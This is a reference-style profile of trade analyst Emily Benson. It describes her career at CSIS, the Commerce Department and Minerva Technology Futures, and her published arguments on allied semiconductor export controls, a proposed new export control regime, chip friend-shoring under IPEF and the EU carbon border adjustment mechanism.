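# Emily Benson: career and published work on trade and technology policy

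## Who is Emily Benson, and what has her career been?

Emily Benson is an American analyst of trade and technology policy. She is head of strategy at Minerva Technology Futures, a firm that advises clients on the geopolitics of artificial intelligence and other advanced technologies. Before that, she was a senior adviser at the US Department of Commerce for about seven months. From 2021 to 2024 she worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large think tank in Washington, where she directed the Project on Trade and Technology. She writes mainly about restrictions on selling chips to China, the friction those restrictions cause between the United States and its allies, and trade relations with Europe.

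### The rules she writes about

Export controls are government rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks whether its product is on the bureau's control list, then looks at the destination, the buyer and the intended use, any of which can trigger a licence requirement. If it needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other departments before approving the application, refusing it or attaching conditions. Some rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology.

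The official purpose of the bureau's work is to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Thea D. Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, described it that way to the Senate Banking Committee in July 2024 and put China's military modernization among its chief concerns (Kendler 2024, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

Much of Benson's work concerns the October 7 export controls, which BIS issued in 2022 and has since updated. They restrict China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. They also restrict its access to chipmaking tools, because a ban on chips alone would push China to make the chips it could no longer buy.

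Few companies can build the most advanced of these machines, and nearly all of them are American, Dutch or Japanese. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography systems that print circuits onto silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States to supply equipment that lays down and etches the layers of a chip. If the United States restricts exports alone, a Chinese chipmaker can still buy some of what it needs from Japan or the Netherlands, and American firms lose the sale, which is why analysts of export controls write so much about allies.

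### Education and early career

Benson earned a joint BA in international affairs and political science at the University of Colorado and an MA in political science at the University of Geneva, according to *Emily Benson*, her biography on the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI) website. Her biographies don't date her degrees or any job before 2021, so the order of her early jobs is partly guesswork.

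During graduate school, Benson spent a summer in the trade section of the European Union's Delegation to the United States, in effect the EU's embassy in Washington. Hinrich Foundation's *Emily Benson*, a biography from her years as a project director at CSIS, lists her subjects at the Delegation as digital regulation and trade remedies. Trade remedies, which Europeans call trade defence, are extra duties on imports that foreign producers sell at unfairly low prices or with the help of subsidies. She therefore saw American trade policy early on from the perspective of a trading partner affected by it.

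She also spent several years at an international law firm, working on sanctions and export controls. The two overlap, but sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, often regardless of the goods involved, while export controls usually apply to particular items. Her biographies do not name the firm. They also list no law degree, so she may not be a lawyer. Firms of this sort mostly help companies comply with the rules, which is different preparation from the purely academic training of many think tank analysts.

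Another early job concerned the illicit trade in art and antiquities from conflict zones. CSIS (2023) described it as work against money laundering. Looted objects are useful for disguising where money came from because they are hard to value and easy to move. The employer is again unnamed.

Immediately before joining CSIS, Benson managed transatlantic legislative relations at the Bertelsmann Foundation. CSIS and the Hinrich Foundation say only that she worked at "a European foundation", but an earlier biography, BST Europe's *Emily Benson*, names the Bertelsmann Foundation. The foundation's own undated staff list gives her title as "Manager, Transatlantic Legislative Relations", which closely matches the CSIS wording. The foundation is the Washington affiliate of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, so she probably worked in the United States. She dealt with trade relations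 and emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, so her professional interest in AI goes back to at least 2021, before ChatGPT and the October 7 controls.

None of her biographies lists a post at the German Marshall Fund.

### CSIS, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Benson joined the Scholl Chair in International Business at CSIS, a trade research programme with several staff. The BST Europe biography, from early in her time there, describes her as an associate fellow who supported the programme's research and was interested in export controls, sustainable trade and the geopolitics of commerce. She was a senior fellow by May 2023, but her biographies do not give the date of the promotion.

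On 15 May 2023 CSIS named her director of a new Project on Trade and Technology, and she remained a senior fellow. In its announcement, CSIS highlighted her research on the 2023 trilateral understanding among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, and her work on carbon border adjustments, which are charges on imports for the carbon emitted in making them. CSIS also called her one of the top American analysts of transatlantic trade, though this was an employer's praise in a press release. Her press record is better evidence of her reach. According to her Hinrich Foundation biography, her commentary and research have appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Foreign Policy* and *Politico*.

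According to the announcement, the project aimed to develop trade policies that would bring the United States and its foreign partners closer together on technology. John Hamre, the president of CSIS, explained that trade and technology policies had become "inextricably linked". For decades, trade negotiators had dealt mostly with tariffs and market access, while a small community of specialists handled export controls. After October 2022, however, a technical rule about lithography machines could reduce the sales of the most valuable company in the Netherlands, and prime ministers became involved. The project sought to study the two fields as one, and CSIS intended it to draw on other parts of the institution, including the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies.

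CSIS's *Project on Trade and Technology* page describes an agenda that covers export controls, semiconductor supply chains, and emerging technologies such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The agenda also includes outbound investment screening, in which a government reviews or blocks its own citizens' investments in sensitive foreign industries. It also covers multilateral export control regimes, which are groups of states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, that agree on common lists of goods for each member to control under its own law. The project's premise is that national security and economic security now largely overlap.

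What Benson published there was broader than chips, and more European. The page lists six pieces by her between December 2023 and July 2024, several of them with co-authors:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | How American and European approaches to trade and climate differ |
| 31 January 2024 | A roadmap for transatlantic trade and climate policy |
| 5 March 2024 | The European Union's role in the Indo-Pacific |
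| 5 April 2024 | Chip overcapacity and the transatlantic response |
| 15 May 2024 | NATO and economic security |
| 9 July 2024 | An economic security strategy for the United States |

Only the April piece is mainly about chips. Her colleague Barath Harithas wrote the project's report on chip smuggling that same month. About half of Benson's work at CSIS was on subjects other than export controls.

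### The Commerce Department, 2024 to 2025

Benson moved from CSIS to the Commerce Department in July 2024. On 19 February 2025, the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reported in *Commerce Dept. Senior Adviser Leaves Agency* (2025) that she was leaving the department, where she had been a senior adviser on trade and technology policy since July. This fits her record at CSIS, which published her last report for the project, *Toward a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, on 9 July 2024. In it, she and Mouradian assessed tariffs, export controls and sanctions as a single set of tools, and called for closer coordination among American agencies and within an enlarged G7. From its publication until December 2024, Harithas wrote or co-wrote the project's new reports and commentaries. The exact day Benson changed jobs is not known.

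The CSIS page for the July 2024 report lists Benson as "Senior Associate (Non-resident)", but this does not show that she had already left the staff when the report came out. The same page describes her co-author Catharine Mouradian as a former programme manager, so CSIS evidently updates these titles after publication.

It is less clear which part of the department she worked in. The KEI biography places her in "a unit focused on geopolitical risk in critical supply chains" but does not name the unit. Neither the biography nor the newsletter places her in BIS, the best-known part of Commerce working on her subject, and the unit's description sounds more like supply chain analysis than licensing or enforcement. This evidence does not support citing her as a former BIS official.

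Benson worked at the Commerce Department during the last months of the Biden administration and the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term. In January 2025 the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips and models. Benson was there at the time, but no published source connects her with drafting the rule.

### Minerva Technology Futures

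When she left, Benson announced on LinkedIn that she was joining an advisory firm focused on geopolitics and technology and would continue working on export controls, AI, investment screening and supply chains. Export Compliance Daily did not name the firm in the opening of its story, but the description fits Minerva Technology Futures, and her biographies show no other employer since. The first dated confirmation is the author note in *Memory Serves* (Benson 2025), a 23 September article on tariffs and chips in US–Korean economic relations, which lists her as Minerva's head of strategy. She therefore joined between February and September 2025, most probably near the start of that period.

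Kevin Allison founded Minerva and is its president. His biography at the Center for European Policy Analysis, *Kevin Allison*, describes Minerva as a geopolitical intelligence and policy advisory firm that specialises in AI and "its associated technology stack", meaning the chips, computing infrastructure and software that AI depends on. Allison was a financial journalist for more than ten years, at the *Financial Times* and Thomson Reuters. He then moved into political risk, as co-head of the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group and as an adviser at Albright Stonebridge Group, the strategy firm that former secretary of state Madeleine Albright founded.

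Firms like this advise clients on what governments are likely to do next. A company deciding where to build a data centre, or whether to buy from a Chinese supplier, wants to know how likely the rules are to change and in which direction. According to her KEI biography, Benson advises clients on geopolitical risks that affect trade and investment decisions in advanced technologies.

Minerva also publishes a newsletter called *Inferences*. Its 2024 archive, Minerva Technology Futures' *Sitemap* (2024), includes pieces on American limits on investment in China, Chinese work on small AI models, the security risk from Chinese cars, Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal in the United Arab Emirates, and Europe's trouble turning research into companies. These pieces predate Benson's arrival, so they are not evidence of her views.

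The firm was previously called Minerva Technology Policy Advisors. Lawfare's *Kevin Allison* and CogX Festival's *Kevin Allison* both use that name, and the latter places the firm in Washington. In the newsletter directory Reletter, *Inferences by Minerva Technology Policy Advisors* lists the old name for Allison and the new one for his co-author, Luke Gbedemah. The founder and the newsletter are the same under both names, so this is one firm. No date for the change has surfaced.

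Benson's move to Minerva affects how readers can assess her work. CSIS paid for the July 2024 report from its general funds, with no direct sponsor, according to the report's web page. At Minerva, she earns her living by advising clients. A note to the Korea article states that the views in it are hers alone, and there is no particular reason to doubt this standard disclaimer. But public descriptions of the firm do not name its clients, so readers cannot check her arguments against their interests.

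She also remains affiliated with CSIS. CSIS's *Experts and Staff* lists her as a non-resident senior associate, an outside affiliate rather than an employee, in the Europe, Russia, and Eurasia Program. Her earlier project there was grouped with the trade and economics scholars, so this role is more focused on Europe than her old job was. The affiliation is active. CSIS's *Europe, Russia, and Eurasia Program* lists a commentary on the EU's economic security policy that she and Federico Steinberg published with CSIS on 4 December 2025.

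### Testimony, and other people called Emily

Benson is not known to have testified before Congress or the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security implications of trade with China. She was not a witness at the commission's June 2023 hearing on Europe and China, although the topic fit her work well. Her biographies mention newspapers and television appearances but no hearings. Analysts at Washington think tanks often testify, and they usually include it in their biographies.

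Benson is most likely to be confused with Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. USCC's *Emily Kilcrease* (2024), the commission's biography of her, lists an earlier post as deputy assistant US trade representative, with responsibility for foreign investment policy. That career matches that of the witness in CNAS's *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 18 January 2024. Benson's report on an American economic security strategy came out less than six months later under a very similar title, and both women have worked at the Commerce Department.

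Readers could also confuse Benson with Emily Weinstein, who has written on export controls and China, or Emily Harding, who has worked on technology and security at CSIS. Reuters hired a different Emily Benson, a digital product executive in London, from the *Financial Times* in May 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Reuters hires FT's Benson as director of consumer product*).

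## What did she argue about sharing chip export controls with allies?

Benson argued that the October 7 controls would fail in the long run unless the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar ones. Nearly all her writing on the question dates from 2023. In January she explained why American controls would leak, and by November she was proposing a new international body to coordinate allied controls.

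### Why one country's controls leak

The Biden administration spent months seeking its allies' support for chip export controls, then issued them in October 2022 without its allies. In *Bargaining Chips* (2023), an article for the magazine *The Diplomat*, Benson argued that the controls could work without allied support for a while at most, because foreign companies could supply similar machines.

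Suppose a Chinese chipmaker is equipping a factory for 14-nanometre chips, which are advanced enough to fall under the controls. It needs etching machines, which carve the circuit pattern into the wafer, and would normally buy them from Lam Research in California. Lam now needs a licence, which BIS refuses by default, so the chipmaker turns to Tokyo Electron. Export control specialists call this kind of substitution backfilling. If the Japanese firm has a comparable machine and its government permits the sale, the factory opens roughly on time. Lam has lost the order, Tokyo Electron has more money to develop its next machine, and the United States has gained almost nothing.

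Tokyo Electron may not have a comparable machine. Benson considered that possibility with Gregory Allen, who then ran the AI governance project at CSIS. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Allen and Benson (2023) explained that Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of some types of tool because American firms dominated them. Entering would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small and unprofitable share of the market. If American firms have to leave China, entry becomes more attractive, because a newcomer gets a large market to itself and can later use what it has learned there to challenge American firms elsewhere.

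Allen and Benson estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They gave no calculation for this. The shorter estimate is plausible for tools where a Dutch or Japanese firm already had something similar, but it is hard to reconcile with their count of 11 types of advanced tool that had no foreign substitute. Some of those are among the most complicated machines in the world, and nobody develops them in a year or two.

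Benson's argument also concerns lost sales. She reported that Lam expected to lose about $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, or 14.5 percent, and that KLA, another American toolmaker, expected to lose nearly $900 million. She put KLA's loss at 33 percent, but that cannot be a share of total sales, since the company sold about $9 billion of equipment a year. Toolmakers use such revenue to pay for research, so a control that lets buyers get the same tools elsewhere can weaken the country that imposes it. However, these were the companies' own forecasts, made when they had good reason to want Washington to restrain their foreign rivals too.

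Other specialists made similar arguments. Her colleague William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, quoted one of his successors in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* as saying that unilateral controls are "like damming half the river". Emily Kilcrease of CNAS argued for allied chip controls in 2023 and returned to the argument in *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025). *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, by other CSIS researchers, described how companies in countries such as the Netherlands and Germany had in the past sold sensitive chipmaking tools to China while American regulators were still discussing their own firms' licence applications.

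### The deal with Japan and the Netherlands

In late January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict their exports of chipmaking tools to China. Some officials preferred to call this an "understanding" because the governments had yet to settle some details. None of the three governments published the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate.

Allen and Benson set out to reconstruct the deal's terms. People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it covered advanced lithography machines and barred Dutch and Japanese firms from backfilling, but it remained unclear which machines counted as advanced.

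Lithography mattered most because Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the world market for its central machines in 2019. The technology has five relevant generations. The newest, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), was an easy case because the Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019. The oldest, I-line, was in wide use by the mid-1980s and is no help in making advanced chips. The three generations in between are all deep ultraviolet machines. Allen and Benson concluded that the arrangement most likely covered the most advanced of these, argon fluoride immersion, but not the other two. Two American studies from 2021, one by a national commission on AI, had identified EUV and immersion machines as the ones to keep from China.

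The limits of Dutch law pointed the same way. The Netherlands already required licences for everything on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. But that list covers a lithography machine only if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. An immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nanometres, so it escapes the first test. For the second, the list prescribes a formula:

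smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It is 1.35 for the best immersion machines, which gives about 50 nanometres in the formula, so the machine again falls outside the export controls. Chipmakers can print much finer features with it by exposing the same layer several times, but the formula doesn't account for this.

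So the Dutch government needed another legal power to stop the sale of an immersion machine. Allen and Benson pointed to Article 4 of the European Union's export control regulation, under which a member state can require a licence for unlisted goods that may contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles. They thought American officials talked so much about Chinese supercomputers and nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch cabinet that it could act without a vote in parliament, where its majority was thin.

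Allen and Benson's guess about the machines was good. A week after the paper came out, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands would restrict deep ultraviolet lithography, and the licence requirement took effect on 1 September. In March, Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking tool, including immersion machines. They were only half right about the law. The Dutch put the machines on a national control list, and the EU published its members' national lists under Article 9 of the regulation, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2023), a bulletin on export controls. Article 9 rests on public security, a broader ground than weapons of mass destruction. But Dutch ministers were able to act under existing powers, which Allen and Benson had expected and ASML had not.

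It was unclear whether the arrangement would stop the leak. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer who had worked in the first Trump White House, called it a possible "Pyrrhic victory", the trade journal WorldECR reported in *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*. He wanted the allies to copy the American rules that go beyond a list of machines, such as those restricting what American citizens may do for Chinese chipmakers and those based on what a factory produces.

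Under the American rules, a factory of SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, cannot buy even ordinary American tools that are also used for older chips if it produces 14-nanometre chips, but a SMIC factory making 28-nanometre chips can. A Dutch or Japanese list of named machines does not by itself restrict sales according to what a factory makes, so a Chinese company could still fill part of an advanced factory with unlisted foreign equipment.

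Benson accepted part of this criticism within months. In September 2023 she and Mouradian wrote the American chapter of *The Post-October 7 World*, a collection of essays on how the countries most important to the chip industry saw the controls. They noted that Japanese nationals working on advanced chip projects abroad did not face the restrictions that Americans did, and described the outcome as a "mini-regime" of three unilateral policy changes. In March, Benson and Allen had dismissed the danger that Japan and the Netherlands would fill the gap, writing "that is not going to happen". The September wording is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

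Outsiders can read the Dutch and Japanese control lists but can't easily tell how strictly the governments apply them. The rules do not name China, because both governments wanted to respect the World Trade Organization's principle of non-discrimination and feared retaliation. A licence requirement that applies to many destinations restricts China only if officials refuse applications to export there, and Allen and Benson warned that the Dutch might never publish a change in how they decide.

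The Dutch and Japanese governments announced further controls in early 2025, according to an analysis that Vandenbroeck republished, but no joint text has become public. As far as is known, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan still control chipmaking tools under separate laws in 2026 and coordinate by negotiation, as Benson and Mouradian described.

### Applying American law to goods made abroad

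The United States could also stop a Dutch machine from reaching China by claiming that American law already covered it. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for a product made abroad with American technology, software or machinery, even if it contains no American parts.

In 2020, Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, was designing its own processors and paying TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC's factories use American tools, so it had to stop when BIS extended the rule that year to chips Huawei designed. Samsung also stopped doing chip business with Huawei. Wonho Yeon, a South Korean economist who contributed to the same collection, noted that Huawei had led the world in smartphone sales in 2020 and then almost entirely left the market.

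Benson and Mouradian argued that the possibility of the United States using the rule affected its talks with the Netherlands. ASML's machines use American software and components, so the United States could have tried to control their export itself if the Dutch government had refused. Benson had gone further in January, writing that the October 7 controls already forbade the sale of Dutch EUV machines to China without an American licence. The later claim is easier to defend because, as she and Mouradian pointed out, the two product rules issued in October 2022 concerned advanced computing and supercomputers, and the Dutch had themselves been refusing EUV licences since 2019.

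Allies resent the rule because it lets Washington make a decision about their companies, even though it is a Dutch minister who answers to the Dutch parliament for ASML's sales. Benson and Mouradian added that Europeans remembered how American sanctions had once raised the price of aluminium products by 15 percent in a week, and how, about a decade before, Washington had used access to the international payments system to push the EU towards American policy on Iran. The chip controls also coincided with $52 billion in American subsidies for chip production, and some allies suspected that the controls were really meant to help American industry. Benson and Mouradian rejected that reading but thought the administration had done too little to rebut it, and urged it to share more of its evidence that China's military was using Western technology.

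South Korea was in the most awkward position. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory chip factories in China, and in October 2022 they got only a one-year waiver to keep supplying those factories with American tools. According to Yeon, China, including Hong Kong, takes 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports. In May 2023 China banned the American company Micron's memory chips from its critical infrastructure, and Washington urged the Korean firms not to take Micron's place. South Korea's vice minister of trade replied that this was "up to our companies". Benson and Allen wanted South Korea to join the controls, and Germany too, because it makes key components for chipmaking tools. But Benson and Mouradian warned that the United States "should not underplay what it is asking of its allies".

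The main argument for pressing allies harder is that coordination takes months of bargaining and ends in compromise. In the meantime, according to the analysis Vandenbroeck republished, China stockpiled foreign equipment. Controls on new machines don't affect those already in China, which can still be used to make advanced chips. In July 2022 the research firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, by running older deep ultraviolet machines over the same layer several times.

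In *Bargaining Chips*, Benson warned that forcing allies to adopt the current controls would leave Washington with less leverage when it next wanted their help, and she doubted that this was the right time to use it. Extending US law to foreign products with American inputs also has a commercial cost, because each extension gives foreign manufacturers more reason to remove those inputs, a practice known as designing out. Benson and Mouradian cited the satellite industry of the 1990s as a precedent. This is a good argument against using the rule often, but it is weaker against a single use where no substitute for the American part exists, because then a company like ASML can't design it out for years.

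American policy ended up combining pressure with negotiation. On 17 October 2023 BIS updated the controls, and the next day CSIS published Benson's note on the changes, *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*. BIS issued a rule on AI chips, made 13 additions to the American blacklist of foreign firms, and restricted several dozen more chipmaking tools. Benson explained that the added tools were meant to match the Dutch and Japanese lists. The United States was now following its allies on some items, as they had followed it on others.

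For certain deep ultraviolet machines, the new American threshold was stricter than the Dutch one. A foreign product is normally exempt from American export controls if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Rhodium Group's *All In* explained that BIS cut the permitted share to zero for certain lithography tools, so any American component would bring the machine under American law. BIS then exempted countries with equivalent controls, so an ally could keep its companies out of the American rule's reach by adopting the restriction itself.

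Benson expected a "fresh round of diplomatic discussions" over the gap with the Dutch. She concluded more broadly that the United States had tightened its controls and extended them to more technologies, and that this would need continuing allied support and better enforcement. The 2018 statute behind the product rule has no expiry date, so Washington can still make the same threat in 2026, and allies know this when they negotiate over chipmaking tools.

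### Wassenaar's limits and the proposal for a new regime

Allies needed a forum if they were going to keep adjusting their chip export controls together. Benson came to think that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the obvious choice, could not serve this purpose.

Much of the trouble with the Wassenaar Arrangement comes from its history. During the Cold War, 17 countries coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. It ceased to function in 1994, and in 1996 its members and other countries set up Wassenaar to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms and related technology anywhere, without naming an adversary. Russia is a member, and members add items to the common list by consensus. Benson and Mouradian compared the list to a constitution, because most members base their national lists on it and some find it legally difficult to control items that aren't on it.

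Each of these features became a problem after 2022. Russia, now under technology controls itself for invading Ukraine, could veto any addition to the list and had essentially halted new ones. Because the list names no country, it could not single out China. The founders designed the arrangement for hardware, which customs officers can inspect, but much of what governments now want to control is software or know-how. Adding technologies was slow even without a hostile member. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from November 2024, each addition requires the agreement of all 42 members and can take up to three years, and there is no procedure for expelling Russia.

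In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (November 2023), Benson and Mouradian compared five options. They admitted that each had conspicuous drawbacks and that none was clearly best, but recommended a new body, the Economic and Technology Security Regime. Its members would coordinate export controls and investment screening, and work together on supply chain problems and industrial subsidies.

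Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein had already proposed the basic idea in May 2022. In *COCOM's daughter?*, they called for a successor to COCOM after dozens of countries imposed joint controls on Russia. Benson's CSIS colleagues soon proposed their own version. She had worked with them on the first of three reports, *Optimizing Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, which compared existing control lists and examined which new technologies deserved controls and at what economic cost. In the third, which she did not co-write, Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich proposed a Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies, with common rules, shared controls and help for members that lack administrative capacity.

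Benson and Mouradian's proposal is broader than others because Benson thought allies would want something in return for joining. In January she had written that they would expect concessions, some financial and some that gave them political cover at home. A body that handles only export controls costs allies sales and gives them little in return. One that also coordinates subsidies and supply chains can offer them more, such as an agreement not to build competing factories for the same kind of chip.

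A broader agreement would be harder to reach. Governments that took months to agree on controls for a few dozen machines would also have to settle subsidies and investment rules, which involve different ministries and lobbies. A contributor to China-US Focus questioned whether even a narrower COCOM-style body was feasible, because allies trade far more with China than they ever did with the Soviet Union. Benson had made a similar observation, that the EU still saw China mainly as a customer while Washington increasingly saw it as a threat. Compensation might narrow that difference, but the United States would have to pay for it, and Benson's published case doesn't estimate the cost.

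Some allies may also lack the legal powers to impose these controls. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, Allen and Goldston (2025) compared whether national laws let governments control listed goods, particular buyers, particular uses, and services such as repair. They found key gaps between the American system and those of its allies. A new regime would not close these gaps by itself, since each member would still have to apply the agreed controls under its own law. But it could give ministers a reason to ask their parliaments for the missing powers, as Wassenaar once did.

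In December 2023 the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported "preliminary" talks among the United States, South Korea and other allies about a new regime for key technologies. As of late 2026, the talks are not known to have produced anything like Benson and Mouradian's proposal. Governments took the easier route of adding similar items to their national lists without waiting for Wassenaar, as Spain, the Netherlands and Lithuania did in 2023. This has worked tolerably well for chipmaking tools because so few countries make the best ones. The argument for a standing regime is strongest for technologies with 15 or 20 suppliers, where this approach would be harder to repeat.

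## What did she propose on supply chains, carbon tariffs and investment?

Benson's other work at CSIS covered moving chip supply chains to friendly countries, the European Union's carbon border adjustment, and screening Western investment in China. In all three areas she wanted governments to collect better data before writing firm rules. The US government, for example, had no reliable figures for the carbon emitted in making a tonne of American steel, and neither it nor the EU knew how much its investors were putting into sensitive Chinese companies.

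### Moving chip production to friendly countries

Benson co-wrote *The Manufacturer's Dilemma* (2021), on reshoring (bringing production home) after the pandemic. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2022), she, Reinsch and Aidan Arasasingham considered friend-shoring, which means moving production to countries that a government trusts. They looked at friend-shoring chips to Europe and to the United States' Quad partners, Australia, India and Japan.

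In May 2023 Benson, Japhet Quitzon and Reinsch wrote about a larger group of countries in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity*. The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) is an economic agreement that the United States launched in 2022 with 13 partners, including Japan and Fiji. It covers trade rules, supply chains, clean energy and corruption but does not cut tariffs.

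In its summary of the project, *Promoting Semiconductor "Friend-Shoring"*, CSIS called IPEF "the most viable vehicle" for friend-shoring chips, partly because the alternatives were weak. The Chip 4 group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan accounted for 82 percent of the industry's output, but its senior officials had first met only that February. The Quad had produced nothing concrete. IPEF's members were already negotiating over supply chains, and Benson and her co-authors thought members could use the same forum to reduce dependence on single suppliers and, later, to coordinate export controls. However, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is not a member of IPEF.

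Benson, Quitzon and Reinsch made eight recommendations to the United States:

1. Set standards for "trusted partners". In *Won't You Be My Friend?*, Reinsch explained that these would be specific, measurable commitments on security and economics.
2. Accept that trust is reciprocal, and treat partners as producers as well as sources of minerals and components.
3. Use IPEF to share information and give early warning of problems in chip supply.
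4. Help members work out what role they could play in the industry, and make trade with them easier.
5. Combine subsidies with trade tools, including tariff concessions, to reduce costs.
6. Change immigration rules to attract skilled workers.
7. Cooperate in attracting companies that are leaving China. Vietnam had done this in 2020 with incentives tailored to individual firms.
8. Be more open about chip subsidies and export controls. Some partner governments told the authors that the subsidy process was a black box.

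Benson and her co-authors admitted that the differences among IPEF's members made the first recommendation difficult. Japan supplied about 35 percent of the world's chipmaking tools and South Korea more than half of its memory chips, while New Zealand made about 0.2 percent of all semiconductors and India imported every chip it used. A standard strict enough to support joint export controls might exclude Malaysia, which was already a centre for packaging chips but whose close trade with China worried them. A standard that all 14 members could meet would do little to help companies decide where to invest. The recommendations do not specify how strict the standard should be.

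IPEF's critics complained most that it offered no market access. *That's What Economic Friends Are For* (2025) quotes Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, who said when she set out the idea of friend-shoring in April 2022 that it would let the United States "continue to securely extend market access". Benson and her co-authors suggested tariff concessions because, they acknowledged, partners still wanted "concrete trade liberalization". But American tariffs on chips were already zero in 2023, so a concession worth having would have involved other goods. In 2019, for instance, Washington had ended duty-free treatment for $5.6 billion of Indian exports. Restoring it would have needed Congress, which had let the programme that provided it lapse.

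American subsidies also worked against friend-shoring. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded them, barred recipients from spending the money abroad. The report concluded that the administration had not reconciled this with IPEF and should put more weight on friend-shoring. Samsung, which paid for the report, was planning a $17 billion plant in Texas and already had six plants in Vietnam. Most of the recommendations are conventional enough that they need not reflect Samsung's funding, but easier trade and more openness about subsidies would have suited the company well.

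The report came too late to influence the IPEF supply chain agreement. On 27 May 2023, three days before CSIS published the report, ministers announced that they had substantially finished negotiating the agreement. It took effect in February 2024 and created a council to plan for critical goods, a network for responding to emergencies, and a board on labour rights. This is close to the third recommendation, but the agreement mostly commits members to consult one another and contains no tariff cuts. Negotiators failed to finish the separate trade part of IPEF in November 2023. Donald Trump promised that month to scrap IPEF if he won the presidency, and in office he has preferred tariffs and bilateral deals. The United States is not known to have formally left the supply chain agreement, but without American interest the agreement seems unlikely to move much chip production.

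### The EU's carbon charge

European manufacturers in heavy industry need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. This raises their costs, so production and its emissions may move to countries with no carbon price, which economists call carbon leakage. To address this, the EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which makes importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity buy certificates for the emissions from producing them.

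Benson, Joseph Majkut, Reinsch and Federico Steinberg explained the scheme in *Analyzing the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, written soon after EU negotiators agreed on its terms in December 2022. The certificate price follows the auction price of EU allowances, and importers get credit for a carbon price already paid abroad. Once the scheme is fully phased in, the calculation is roughly:

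charge = tonnes imported × emissions per tonne × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid)

Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel, and making each tonne emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the steelmaker has already paid €20 per tonne at home, the importer owes 1,000 × 2 × (80 − 20), or €120,000. If the steelmaker had paid no carbon price at home, the importer would owe €160,000.

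Benson and her co-authors pointed out that the credit depends on what the steelmaker actually paid, not the official price. If its government had given it free allowances for half its emissions, it would have paid an average of only €10 per tonne, and the charge would be €140,000.

The charge is lower at first because EU steelmakers will keep receiving some free allowances until 2034, and importers can deduct a matching amount. If European producers got free allowances for 1.3 of the 2 tonnes, an importer with no carbon price at home would pay for the other 0.7 tonnes, or €56,000.

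Benson and her co-authors expected a modest effect on American exports. The United States sells Europe relatively little of what the scheme covers, and its producers often emit less than their competitors. In a separate commentary, *The United States Should Learn to Live with EU CBAM*, Majkut cited Boston Consulting Group estimates that the charge would raise the price of American steel in Europe by 6 percent and of Chinese steel by 18 percent.

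Without a federal carbon price, however, American exporters have no payment to deduct. Complying with environmental standards costs them money, but there is no accepted way to convert that cost into a carbon price. One sentence in the brief states that current federal standards "will meet the EU threshold", but it is almost certainly missing a "not", because it contradicts the surrounding argument.

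Benson had been more critical in a 2022 commentary of her own, *The CBAM, Sectoral Averages, and the Need for Granularity*. She objected to charging each company according to its industry's average emissions. If the average is 2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, a firm that has spent heavily to reach 1.2 still pays for 2. It has then paid twice, for cleaner production and again at the border, and has less reason to invest. She wanted the European Parliament to amend the proposal and suggested better tracking of renewable electricity, including certificates showing the hour it was generated.

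The final agreement prioritised data from individual firms, with averages as a fallback, which addressed much of her objection. Her remedy fits the final rules less well because, for steel and aluminium, they count direct emissions from production but not those from generating the electricity used, so a steelmaker does not reduce its charge by buying cleaner power. In August 2026, Rooper wrote in *Getting CBAM's Emissions Measurement and Verification Right* that the available ways of complying still penalised producers with lower emissions.

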